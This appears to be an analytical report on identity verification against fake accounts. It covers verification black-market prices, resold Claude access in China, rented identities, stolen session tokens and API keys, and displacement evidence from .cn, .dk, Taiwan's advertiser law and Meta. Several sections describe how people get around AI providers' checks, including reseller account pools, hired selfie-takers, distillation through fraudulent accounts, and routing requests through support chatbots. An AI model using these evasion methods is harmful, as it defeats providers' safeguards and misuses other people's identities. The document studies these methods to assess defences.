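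The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks asking prices for verifications across 546 platforms, including OpenAI, and 198 countries and territories. According to its *Methodology*, the team found 17 vendors, concentrated on the ten with the most web traffic, and built the index from a handful with public price lists. Each average gives more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock. The index doesn't record how many verifications people buy.

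In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Prices also varied by platform:

| Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
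| Telegram | $0.89 |
| Amazon | $0.12 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. This is some evidence that SIM registration makes fake accounts more expensive, whatever its effect on crime. But Russia also requires ID for a SIM card, and Russian numbers were among the cheapest, so an ID rule alone doesn't make numbers scarce.

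A platform's own vetting also seems to matter. The Jerusalem Post reported that a US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. The SIM rules are the same for both, and Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, thinks WhatsApp may vet its users more strictly. WhatsApp says it looks at technical and behavioural signals as well as the phone number. Demand could explain part of the price gap, since WhatsApp users see each other's numbers and a scammer may need a local one.

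Prices before elections give some evidence of that demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the countries about to vote. Facebook and Instagram prices were not linked to elections in this way, probably because an account can post about an election without readers noticing that it is registered in another country. The researchers suspect that influence operations were buying accounts, but the prices don't identify the buyers. The increase was far too small to deter anyone, since 15% of the average WhatsApp price is about 15 cents.

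A cheap verification may not work. When the researchers tried to open US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's verifications succeeded 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A buyer who has to pay for failures would spend nearly five times the advertised price with the worse vendor for each one that worked. Platforms can recognise many of the virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk, whereas a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. Some people pay nothing and use disposable phone numbers that websites offer free to anyone. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) found that the ones it studied received more than 1.4 million messages a week, some of them from banks.

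After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors had stopped selling Russian numbers by September 2025, but vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. In April 2025, Britain became the first country in Europe to outlaw SIM farms, and the Cambridge team hopes to track the law's effect in its price data.

### Verification as a tax on accounts

*Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, an earlier study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, shows what makes such prices change. The researchers found 14 merchants selling Google accounts that had already passed a phone check. The researchers bought 2,217 accounts from seven of the merchants and later another 2,478, for a total of 4,695. They also examined 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse.

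The phone-verified accounts cost between $85 and $500 per thousand, 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without a phone check. All worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% within a month. A buyer who paid $85 for a thousand accounts would have had 320 left after a month, which works out to about 27 cents per remaining account.

The 2014 conference paper *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* reports that the market price of phone-verified Google accounts fell by 30 to 40% during the study, although Google still required phone verification. The fall coincided with heavy use of free internet phone numbers and of short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia. After Google blocked some of the free numbers in January 2014 and limited many others to verifying one account each, the price returned to its earlier level. The merchants adapted within months. In April, only 12% of newly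 bought accounts used numbers from the phone company that had previously supplied 80% of them, and some used internet phone services the researchers had not seen before.

So the check worked like a tax on each account, and its size depended on the price of the cheapest phone number Google would accept. A tax of 10 or 50 cents stops only the uses that earn less than that per account. Unlike the proceeds of an ordinary tax, the money goes to people who sell ways around the check, and they can spend it on finding new ones.

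In the Cambridge data, a single text message costs 26 cents in the US, which is within the range that Thomas and colleagues paid for a finished account more than ten years earlier. The comparison is loose because the products differ, but there's little sign that a decade of phone checks has made fake accounts expensive.

Thomas and colleagues recommend tracking the black-market price of accounts as an early warning, since a fall suggests that a defence is failing. An AI company could do this by regularly buying verified accounts for its own service. It would then learn how much an attacker has to pay to get past its identity check, which it can't learn by counting the accounts it bans.

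### How resold access to Claude reaches China

The fullest evidence about AI accounts comes from China, where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Customers there need a foreign phone number and a foreign payment card, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies more than half owned by firms based in China or other unsupported regions. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the resale business that developed in response to these barriers. Buyers include students, professors, hobbyists and technology companies, most of whom want help writing software.

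The business divides into stages, and hardly anyone runs all of them. Account merchants open or acquire Claude accounts in bulk, using phone numbers and payment cards from other suppliers. Resellers, known in Chinese as transfer stations, buy access from the merchants, forward customers' requests through a pool of accounts, and take payment in yuan. Some customers are themselves small resellers. When Anthropic bans a pool of accounts, the merchants and customers remain, and according to Qian a reseller can be running again within hours.

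Anthropic sees only the reseller's accounts. Even if it had checked a passport for each account, the name on file would belong to whoever passed the check, and the user typing the request would be separated from that person by several transactions. Limiting the number of agents per person doesn't work well either, because hundreds of customers can look like one busy account.

No one has measured the whole trade in resold AI access. *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing told The Information that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and similar services. In *Free tokens for sale*, Okta, which sells login security, found an English-language reseller with 872 active users and judged the Chinese-language market to be much larger.

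Resellers typically charge 70 to 90% less than Anthropic. They can do so partly because they collect free trial credit, share one subscription among several customers, and in some cases pay with stolen cards, so the discount doesn't show that Anthropic's controls cost them almost nothing. Some also deliver a cheaper model than the customer ordered. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by the German research centre CISPA, in which a service sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test where the genuine model scored 84%. Chinese developers said, to Qian or publicly, that resellers make their real profit by selling customers' conversations, for instance to train other models. Qian could not verify how common this is.

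In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their aim was distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

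That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A programmer could easily make that many in a few weeks, so a cap on each account would probably have caught few of them. Anthropic instead found the accounts by what they had in common, such as payment methods, timing and very similar prompts. It says it used technical data attached to the requests to trace false accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, without verified names.

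### What changed after the identity checks

Those accounts date from before Anthropic began identity checks in April 2026, so they show only the weakness of phone and card checks. The new check may have had some effect. The Information reported that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in the week after the announcement, but did not know whether the new rule was the reason. The co-founder switched to Codex from OpenAI, which also barred customers in China but did not require ID at the time.

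Accounts were still on sale in June, after the check, on the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram, according to the WIRED article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. In September, *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) still reported discounts of 70 to 90%. If the check had made accounts scarce, prices should have risen.

But Anthropic checks only some users. Much resold access also comes through cloud companies' free credits for new customers, which the passport check doesn't cover. The steady discounts are therefore weak evidence that people can beat the check and better evidence that resellers rarely face it.

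Large companies may not need resellers. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* cites people familiar with the matter who said that Ant Financial gave its staff corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore company. A business check would have found a real company with a real address in Singapore. This is why Anthropic now asks who owns a customer as well as where it is.

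### Paying people to pass the check

Someone trying to get past a selfie check can fake a face or pay another person to take the check. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Persona, the firm that runs Anthropic's checks, rejected more than 27 million selfies as fraudulent across all its clients in the first half of 2026, and that 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated image. These figures almost necessarily leave out identity rental, because the hired person's passport is genuine and their face matches it, so the software has nothing false to detect.

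There is still little evidence of hired people in the Claude market. Qian writes that recruiters travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to find people for in-person checks. He cites informal conversations and desk research in a footnote, but gives no numbers or named cases.

In November 2026 a user of the Chinese social network RedNote claimed to have ridden a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to verify Claude accounts. Nobody has confirmed that any of these deals took place. The Hong Kong outlet HK01 did find advertisements for Claude accounts in the names of Indonesians, at 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340) depending on the subscription. The sellers would not guarantee the accounts against later bans by Anthropic.

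A similar story comes from Russia, where intermediaries reportedly charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles, perhaps $50 to $60, to get a Claude account verified. They recruit citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan on building sites, according to Antipov's *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается* (2026). Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) credits the story to the Telegram channel Baza, so the two reports may well have the same source.

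The Russian customers seem mostly to be people who want to write software. Some users had first verified with genuine Russian documents, and complained in October that Anthropic then banned them, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026). Some Chinese users lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport and others kept them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported. Anthropic lists account creation from an unsupported location among its reasons for banning people who have passed the identity check.

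The rental market grows when a service also uses identity checks to exclude whole countries. If a service verified people only to hold them responsible, most customers would have no reason to hide, and intermediaries would have to rely on criminals for income. Excluding whole countries creates a large group of harmless customers who will pay to use somebody else's name. Their money supports recruiters whom fraudsters can also hire. Anthropic has security and legal reasons for its country rules, but the rules probably make its identity check less reliable for tracing misuse.

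People already sell verified identities, including biometric ones. Qian reports that dealers collected iris scans in Cambodia and Kenya for World (then called Worldcoin) and sold the resulting identities for less than $30. According to Commsrisk, complicit resellers charge scam call centres premium prices for internet phone accounts that have already passed ordinary identity checks.

If these prices are even roughly right, getting past a document or biometric check costs an operator at least a hundred times as much as getting past a phone check. A rented or resold identity costs $30 to $60, while a British or American phone verification costs 10 to 26 cents.

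### North Korean workers with American names

Court records provide firmer evidence that rented identities can go undetected for years. North Korea earns foreign currency by having its IT specialists take remote jobs at Western companies under other people's names. In November 2025, three American men pleaded guilty in Georgia to letting such workers use their identities between 2019 and 2022. According to the US Justice Department, they kept the employers' laptops at home and installed software that let the workers operate them from abroad. Two of them also took drug tests for the workers.

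The jobs paid about $1.28 million in salaries. One of the three men, a serving soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, and the others at least $3,450 and $4,500. These sums add up to about 5% of the salaries, so renting an identity cost very little compared with the pay it could bring in. The employers had carried out more checks than an AI company does, including one that someone had to attend in person, and the hired people turned up for them.

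Christina Chapman of Arizona ran a larger operation, mostly with stolen identities. It placed workers at 309 US companies under the names of 68 Americans and brought in more than $17 million. In July 2025, a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. Employers reported the workers' wages to the tax authorities under the victims' names, so some victims appeared to owe tax on money they had never received.

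In both cases the police reached the helpers in the United States but mostly could not reach the people who did the work. Even so, an American who considers renting out an identity now has to weigh a prison sentence against a few thousand dollars, which should make American identities scarcer and more expensive. The threat of prison is much less likely to worry a villager on Sumatra who has taken cash for a selfie and may not know what the account is for.

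### When a $30 identity pays for itself

Suppose an operator buys a verified identity for $30, based on the iris price, and a platform lets each verified person run ten agents. The identity then adds $3 to the cost of each agent. A spam agent that would earn 50 cents before the platform blocks it is no longer worth running, but an agent that obtains $300 in fraudulent refunds still makes $297.

Bans reduce the operator's income, because some identities get caught before they earn anything. Let *C* be the price of an identity, *k* the number of agents it allows, *g* the gain from each agent that is not caught, and *b* the share of identities that the platform bans in time. The expected profit from one identity is (1 − *b*)*kg* − *C*. Buying identities stops being profitable when *b* reaches

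$$b^* = 1 - \frac{C}{kg}$$

For frauds worth $300 per agent, the platform would need to ban these shares of the identities before they earn anything:

| Price of an identity | Agents allowed | Added cost per agent | Share the platform must ban in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 10 | $3 | 99% |
| $30 | 1 | $30 | 90% |
| $60 | 10 | $6 | 98% |
| $60 | 1 | $60 | 80% |
| $150 | 10 | $15 | 95% |
| $150 | 1 | $150 | 50% |

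Raising the price of an identity from $30 to $150 makes little difference when each identity supports ten agents. With one agent per identity, a platform would need to ban 50% of fraudulent identities, rather than 90%, to eliminate the operator's profit, and a good fraud team might manage that. Google disabled 68% of the accounts in the 2014 study within a month. If a platform banned 68% of fraudulent identities before they earned anything, an operator would still take in an average of $960 per $30 identity with ten agents on each, compared with $96 with one.

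For spam, the speed of the ban matters more. Suppose a spam agent earns 50 cents a day for as long as it runs. Ten agents sharing a $30 identity earn back its price in six days, but a single agent needs 60. A platform that takes a month to notice a spammer can therefore still make spam unprofitable by limiting each identity to one agent.

The sum leaves out two things. Identities may become more expensive as operators use them up, because recruiters must keep finding new people if a platform stores the faces it has banned. But operators can also use one identity at many services. Anton Dek, the lead author of the *Science* paper, says a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, which is how vendors can sell verifications for pennies. If a rented person passes the check at 20 services and runs ten agents at each, the $30 comes to 15 cents per agent, and spam that earns 50 cents is profitable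 again. Services could prevent this by sharing their bans, although the privacy rules in several agent-ID designs make that difficult.

The extra cost of an identity is therefore a good defence against high-volume misuse with small gains. A platform can't rely on that cost to stop frauds worth hundreds of dollars, so it has to catch the agents early or limit how much each one can take.

### Stolen logins and keys

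Account takeover needs no accomplice. The account holder passed the check honestly, and an outsider uses the account without permission.

Kirk, who works for Okta, examined data stolen by malware from 5,871 computers in 162 countries and released on Telegram in August 2026. It contained thousands of session tokens that still worked for large technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one can often enter the account without a password or a second check. The data also included dozens of working API keys, which a thief can use at the owner's expense.

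Victims may learn of the theft from their bill. One software architect owed $25,000 for usage that somebody else had run up in April, and one organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million. Both cases come from a company that sells protection against such theft, and they don't show how common it is.

Resellers can also use a company's AI service without stealing anything from it. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, notes that they send their customers' requests through businesses' unprotected support chatbots. The AI company then sees a legitimate business customer whose chatbot has become unusually busy.

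The best-known figures on preventing account takeover come from Google and are seven years old. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) reported that a code sent by text message stopped all automated attacks, 96% of mass phishing attacks and 76% of attacks on chosen individuals. A prompt on the user's own phone stopped 90% of the targeted attacks. Nobody who logged in only with a physical security key fell for targeted phishing during the study. Google did not demand such proof at every login because that would have made it harder for honest users to log in. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when Google asked for it.

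All these measures protect the login itself. The software behind Kirk's data steals the session data that a successful login leaves on the computer, so we can infer little about that kind of theft from Google's percentages. OpenAI requires applicants to its security programme to use a physical key, which should protect them from phishing, but a stolen session could still work unless OpenAI ties it to the device. Kirk recommends watching for tokens that suddenly appear in a new place, and limiting each API key's spending and the internet addresses that can use it. A spending limit also reduces the harm an intruder can do with the owner's agents.

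Verification may make accounts more attractive to thieves, because a stolen account is worth more if the service gives verified users more capable tools and more trust. The 2014 prices fit this, since buyers paid 10 to 100 times more for phone-verified accounts. But nobody seems to have compared theft before and after a service began checking identities. Kirk attributes the current rise in theft to the cost of using the best models, which would tempt thieves with or without verification.

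Renting may also be a better deal than stealing for most criminals. A seller offered Okta's researchers a newly created account for $40 and said it would last longer than a hacked one. The seller turned out to be a swindler, but the reasoning makes sense, because a real owner may notice the intruder and complain. In 2019, hackers for hire charged about $750 to break into a specific person's account, more than ten times the reported price of a rented verification. At that price, targeted theft is worthwhile mainly for accounts that recruiters can't easily obtain, such as those of security firms with access to looser safeguards. Logins stolen by the thousand are much cheaper, so some ordinary verified accounts will still be stolen.

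### The wrong name on the record

When a rented or stolen name is on the record, the consequences for its owner depend on how the operator got it. The owner of a hijacked account can point to a strange location or an unexplained bill. Someone whose documents a criminal used to open a new account may not know that the account exists, like the Americans whose names appeared on other people's wages. People who sold a selfie are partly to blame because they took money to pass the check, but Qian warns that dealers can resell their faces to open bank accounts or invent employment records, leaving the sellers in legal trouble.

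Stolen login tokens also give thieves personal details they can use for further theft. In Kirk's data, nearly 18% of one type of token contained names, phone numbers or email addresses in readable form.

An investigator can reduce the risk of accusing the wrong person by treating the verified name as a lead and looking for separate evidence of who instructed the agent. Devices, payments and timing can provide it, as they did when Anthropic traced the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. But operators who go to the trouble of renting an identity will often hide these traces too, so this evidence is likely to be weakest when the name is false.

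A platform can also repeat the check when control of an account seems to have changed, for instance by asking for a new selfie after a login from an unfamiliar device. This should stop many thieves, and buyers who have lost touch with the person they paid. It is less effective against an operator who keeps the hired person on call, as the operators on Idena did. In September 2026 Persona introduced a service that re-examines suspicious checks after people have passed them, though Antipov could not establish whether Anthropic uses it.

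## Domain names, advertisers and age checks: where displacement was measured

An operator who finds borrowed identities too expensive can move to a service that doesn't require one. The fifth premise is that moving won't work, because the people a rule keeps out have no other way to do the same harm. Nobody has measured this for AI agents. But domain registries, advertising platforms and adult websites have all suddenly started requiring proof of identity or age, and some of the effects were recorded.

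### Spammers leave China for Russia

A domain name is a website's address, and the registry in charge of its ending decides who may register it. China's registry, CNNIC, runs .cn. Spammers buy names in bulk because filters soon block any name that appears in spam. For much of 2007 and 2008, CNNIC offered .cn names for one yuan (12 to 15 US cents), and buyers needed few documents.

In December 2009 CNNIC began requiring applicants to submit a written form with a business licence and an identity card, and stopped private individuals from registering, Krebs on Security (2010) reported. The lowest price also rose, to 69 yuan, or about $10.

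Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, measured how spammers responded. They combined three collections of spam from mid-November 2009 to mid-March 2010. Two contained all the mail sent to domains with no real users, and the third came from decoy email accounts. They also tracked a popular blacklist of spam domains and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 randomly chosen spam domains.

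Within days, spammers almost stopped registering .cn names. They immediately registered a burst of names under Russia's .ru, which they had rarely used, and from mid-January their .ru registrations climbed to the level they had reached in .cn. Their registrations under .com, .net and .org stayed steady.

Spam messages kept advertising .cn sites for about six weeks after the rule, and then .ru sites replaced them within a week. Liu and colleagues suggest that spammers had a stock of cheap .cn names and used it up first. The rule applied only to new registrations, so spammers kept the names they had already bought. A check on new accounts for AI agents would have the same gap if operators could open accounts before it began.

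Liu and colleagues report that the total volume of spam did not change. The move from .cn to .ru has a displacement quotient of about −1, which means that displacement cancelled the whole local gain.

Krebs on Security found the same pattern in separate data. In late March 2010, a researcher at the Internet Systems Consortium found about 1,870 newly registered rogue pharmacy domains in one day's spam. Of these, 1,366 were .ru domains and only 18 were .cn.

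This is the clearest measurement of displacement in any of these cases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks. CNNIC raised the price about seventyfold when it demanded documents, and Liu and colleagues treat the episode mainly as evidence that spammers care about price. Much of the drop in registrations also came shortly before CNNIC announced the rule, perhaps because some spammers had inside knowledge. The count of spam domains was also noisy, because one network of hijacked computers was flooding the internet with messages containing random .com addresses, most of which did not exist. A small net reduction in spam could therefore have gone unnoticed.

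Russia introduced its own rule on 1 April 2010, requiring a copy of a passport or company registration papers. Experts who spoke to Krebs expected the spammers to move again. The spam data that Liu and colleagues used to follow the earlier move end two weeks before that rule began, so they can't show whether Russia's rule was harder to escape than the first country's.

### What happened when a registrar closed the sites

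Liu and colleagues also studied an intervention that targeted existing sites. In September 2010 the domain seller eNom agreed to shut down illegal online pharmacies reported to it by LegitScript, a company that vets pharmacies. eNom had sold 1,223 of the 14,286 .com pharmacy domains that spammers were advertising. It suspended 825 of the 1,223, or 67%.

The owners moved only 151 of the domains, or 12%, to another seller. One pharmacy network made 100 of those moves, all to the same seller over three days in October, probably to get ahead of further suspensions. Liu and colleagues think owners moved the names they had invested in, for instance by getting them to rank well in search engines, and abandoned the rest.

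The suspensions therefore caused spammers a real loss, unlike the Chinese rule. But eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy domains, and spammers could easily buy new names elsewhere. Liu and colleagues conclude that local measures are unlikely to work, and that stricter registration rules, such as requiring photo ID, would have to apply worldwide to have much effect.

### Denmark's fake shops

Denmark had much better results, at least within .dk. In November 2017 the .dk registry began checking the identity of Danish and foreign domain holders. According to the registry, now called Punktum dk, Danes prove who they are with the national electronic ID, and the registry compares the result with the population or company register. It assesses foreign holders for risk and asks only the riskier ones for documents. It also publishes most holders' names, so the public can identify them too.

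DIFO, the foundation responsible for .dk, counted 3,075 probable scam shops in November 2017, or 6.73% of all active .dk web shops. These shops sold counterfeit goods or existed to collect credit card details. By the end of March 2018 their number had fallen 85% to 475, or 1.03% of active shops. The percentages imply about 46,000 active shops on both dates, so there is no sign that the check drove away many honest shops.

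The counts come from a report that a consultancy, EIT DK, prepared for DIFO, which had an interest in a good result. They cover shops suspected of infringing intellectual property, so they may include honest shops and miss other kinds of fraud. There was also no comparison group, but an 85% fall in four months is too large to dismiss as a normal fluctuation.

DIFO did not report whether the same sellers opened shops under other domain endings. The Chinese rule would have looked at least as successful as the Danish one if judged by .cn names alone.

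Sites that break Danish law may now mostly use domains outside .dk. Danish telecoms companies currently block 3,578 domains under court orders, according to Punktum dk's review of 2025. Only seven of them end in .dk, while about 1,000 end in .com. The figures show that a site can serve Danes without a .dk domain, but nearly all the orders concern intellectual property or gambling, and without a count from before 2017 the figures can't show that anyone moved.

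A fake shop may still lose more by moving than a spammer does. A spam link works much the same whether it ends in .cn or .ru, but a Danish shopper may trust a .dk address more than an unfamiliar one. If so, some of the Danish reduction was probably a real gain, even if many of the sellers reopened elsewhere. Testing this would have required counting Danish-language fake shops under every domain ending, or the money Danes lost to them.

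### Taiwan's rule for advertisers

In 2023, Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, asked for more time but still failed to satisfy the regulators. This account comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters described in a December 2025 investigation, which Carrier Management republished.

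The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 went further. Since 1 January 2025, Google, Line, Meta and TikTok have had to verify everyone who places or pays for an ad that people in Taiwan can see, and the ad must normally name them. The check depends on the advertiser's risk and can involve a digital signature, a one-time code or a match with a bank account, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. Some of these methods are much weaker proof of identity than others. A platform must also remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of an official notice, or it may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser.

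Taiwan's regulators told Meta that they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its profit in Taiwan and that leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

The actual fines were far smaller, totaling about $590,000 in 2025. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the government fined Meta NT$1 million in May 2025 over two ads, and then NT$15 million (about $500,000) over 23 more cases in which it had not disclosed who was behind an ad. TVBS News reported another fine, of NT$2.5 million, after complaints about 1,763 ads, of which 1,686 lacked proper information about the advertiser. Meta had estimated that ads worth $342 million a year in Taiwan broke its rules before the new law, so the threat probably influenced the company much more than the fines did. The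 complaints also show that many ads still lacked the required names months after the duty began.

### Why the official figures are so much larger than Meta's

Meta's own tests found that verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore, which has a similar rule, by as much as 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. Later government figures are even better:

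| Source of the count | What it covers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore, immediately after verification | Down by up to 29% |
| Ministry, 2025 | Investment scam ads | Down 96% |
| Ministry, 2025 | Impersonation scam ads | Down 94% |
| Ministry, 2026 | High-risk financial and investment ads | From 77,484 a week at the 2024 peak to 388 in June 2026 |
| Ministry, 2026 | Impersonation scam ads | From 38,139 a week at the 2024 peak to 670 in June 2026 |

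The 2026 figures come from the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026). They compare the worst week of 2024 with an average week in June 2026, which makes the fall look larger than a comparison of two averages would.

The counts also differ in scope, since the ministry counted two kinds of scam ad over a long period and Meta's figure is for the immediate effect of one measure on scam ads generally. If verification had removed 29% of the 77,484 investment ads in the peak week, about 55,000 would have remained. Something else must have removed nearly all of those, or verification must have become much more effective over time.

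Other measures were in place at the same time. The ministry had been scanning platforms for scam ads since December 2023, and in September 2024 it opened a website where the public could report them. By July 2026 the site had received 1.1 million reports, and officials had confirmed about half of them as fraud. Weekly ads with fake celebrities fell from over 30,000 in May 2024 to under 1,000 a year later, and the ministry itself credited its AI scanning for the drop, according to the Taipei Times (June 2025).

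The timing is another reason not to credit verification alone. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* (2025) notes that the ministry announced a decline in scam ads in December 2024. The duty to verify all advertisers began the following month. Some platforms may have started checking early, but the 24-hour removal rule was already law.

Meta's 29% could understate the long-term effect, though. Verification can make other measures work better, because a banned advertiser needs a new identity as well as a new account. The Ministry of Digital Affairs still seems to see banned advertisers coming back as a problem, since its priorities for 2026 include stronger blacklists and a search for related accounts to prevent it.

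A platform can also make scam ads harder for officials to find. In Japan, Meta staff worked out which words regulators searched for in the company's public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. A Japanese legislator then praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone replied that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform. That is a fair point about those ads, but the search results no longer show how common scams are. Reuters does not report that Meta did this in Taiwan. Still, a count would be more convincing if it came from the feeds of randomly chosen users rather than from searches a platform can predict.

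Fraud statistics avoid this problem because victims report losses wherever they saw the scam. Taiwanese police recorded 43% fewer telephone and online fraud cases in July 2026 than in August 2024, and losses were 71% lower, according to figures that Kocpc quotes. This is good evidence that scammers did not simply move to unregulated platforms and take as much money from people in Taiwan. But the figures compare only two months, and reflect police work and public warnings as well as advertising rules. Scams are also still common, with 82% of respondents in Taiwan reporting exposure to investment scams in a 2026 survey by the anti-scam alliance GASA and the caller-identification app Whoscall.

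So Taiwan probably reduced fraud against its own residents, and verification probably accounts for a modest part of that reduction. None of these figures covers people in other countries.

### Blocked ads that moved on their own

Meta found that its own ad system was moving the harm to other countries. An advertiser can choose several countries for one campaign, and the system decides how often to show the ad in each. If the advertiser is unverified, the system can't show the ad in Taiwan, so it shows the ad more often in the campaign's other countries.

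In a hypothetical case, a scammer pays $1,000 to advertise in five countries, and Meta's system spends $200 in each. Taiwan then requires verification. The system now spends $250 in each of the other four, so the scammer still gets $1,000 worth of ads without having to find a new country or even notice the rule. Advertising falls by $200 in Taiwan and rises by $200 elsewhere, which again gives a quotient of −1.

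The real figure isn't public. Reuters reported that Meta recovered "much of" the lost revenue, which suggests that some of the spending disappeared. The harm may not have moved in proportion to the spending, since an ad written for Taiwan could persuade fewer people in Brazil. But a Meta document from March 2025 said that the revenue had gone to "the remaining target countries" and that "this would go for harm as well."

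This differs from displacement in the crime studies, where the offender decides to go elsewhere. Here a company kept selling advertising outside Taiwan to customers it had refused to serve there. It could have prevented much of this displacement by stopping an advertiser's whole campaign until the advertiser passed the check, but it would have lost the revenue.

Scammers can choose the open countries themselves. In November 2025, Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, bought ads asking people if they wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's system did not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, but the ads reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and more than three dozen contacted him.

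Horwitz used accounts obtained through advertising agencies, some of them official Meta partners, for a sign-up fee of $30 or less and a commission. This closely resembles identity rental, except that the rented account belonged to an agency whose ads Meta treated more leniently. After Reuters presented its findings, Meta deleted its partner directory and put some partners under review.

By then, India had a rule that covered only some ads. Meta's *Verification and transparency requirements for advertisers targeting users in India* (2025) announced checks for ads about securities and investments, which were to start taking effect in late July. Horwitz's ads offering an investment return still ran there. Meta may have put them in another category, or an agency account may have satisfied the check. A rule for one type of ad works only if the platform recognises ads of that type.

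### The cost of checking everyone

Meta's staff understood that the solution was to verify advertisers everywhere. They estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, because Meta would have to block unverified advertisers. That would be nearly $8 billion of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. One outside firm quoted at least $20 per advertiser for the checks. The obstacle wasn't technical, since according to the documents Meta could introduce full verification in any country in less than six weeks.

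Meta decided to accept universal verification only where a law required it. It considered announcing a worldwide programme in 2025, postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Like the banks, Meta would have paid for checks that mostly benefit other people.

Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools. He denied that Meta had tried to weaken regulation, and said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Meta's analysis of Taiwan gives some support to his view of verification. It found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details, but the advertisers who had submitted them still produced a lot of it.

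A large platform can verify most of its advertisers. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all of them, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90%. No one seems to have published a study of whether scammers then moved from Google to Meta. Check My Ads, an American campaign group that wants identity checks for all advertisers, says that scammers do move between platforms because there is no common standard. Its campaign announcement, *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026), gives no figures to support this.

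Meta has since moved closer to Google's position. In March, Meta (2026) said it wanted verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% at the time. It plans for the checks to cover the riskiest categories, and says the other 10% of revenue will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

Share of revenue is a poor measure of safety because scammers can cause much of the harm while bringing in little of the revenue. Reuters reported that the scam ads Meta considers "high risk" bring in as much as $7 billion a year. If a tenth of Meta's 2024 revenue came from unverified advertisers, that would be about $16 billion, enough to include all of those ads. Whether the target reduces fraud depends on how well Meta can distinguish scammers from legitimate businesses before verifying them. In a 2022 analysis, Meta found that 70%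 of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products, so it would make sense to verify new accounts first.

Regulators have continued to press for more checks on advertisers. Meta extended its checks to riskier advertisers reaching people in Thailand (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). According to the finding, millions of scam ads received billions of views in the EU, and Meta failed to take adequate measures against fake accounts that post such ads in bulk, often automatically. The Commission suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta could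 be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Meta rejects the finding and says it removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, catching 92% of them before any user complained (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook*). That shows a lot of effort, but it doesn't measure how many people saw the scam ads that remained.

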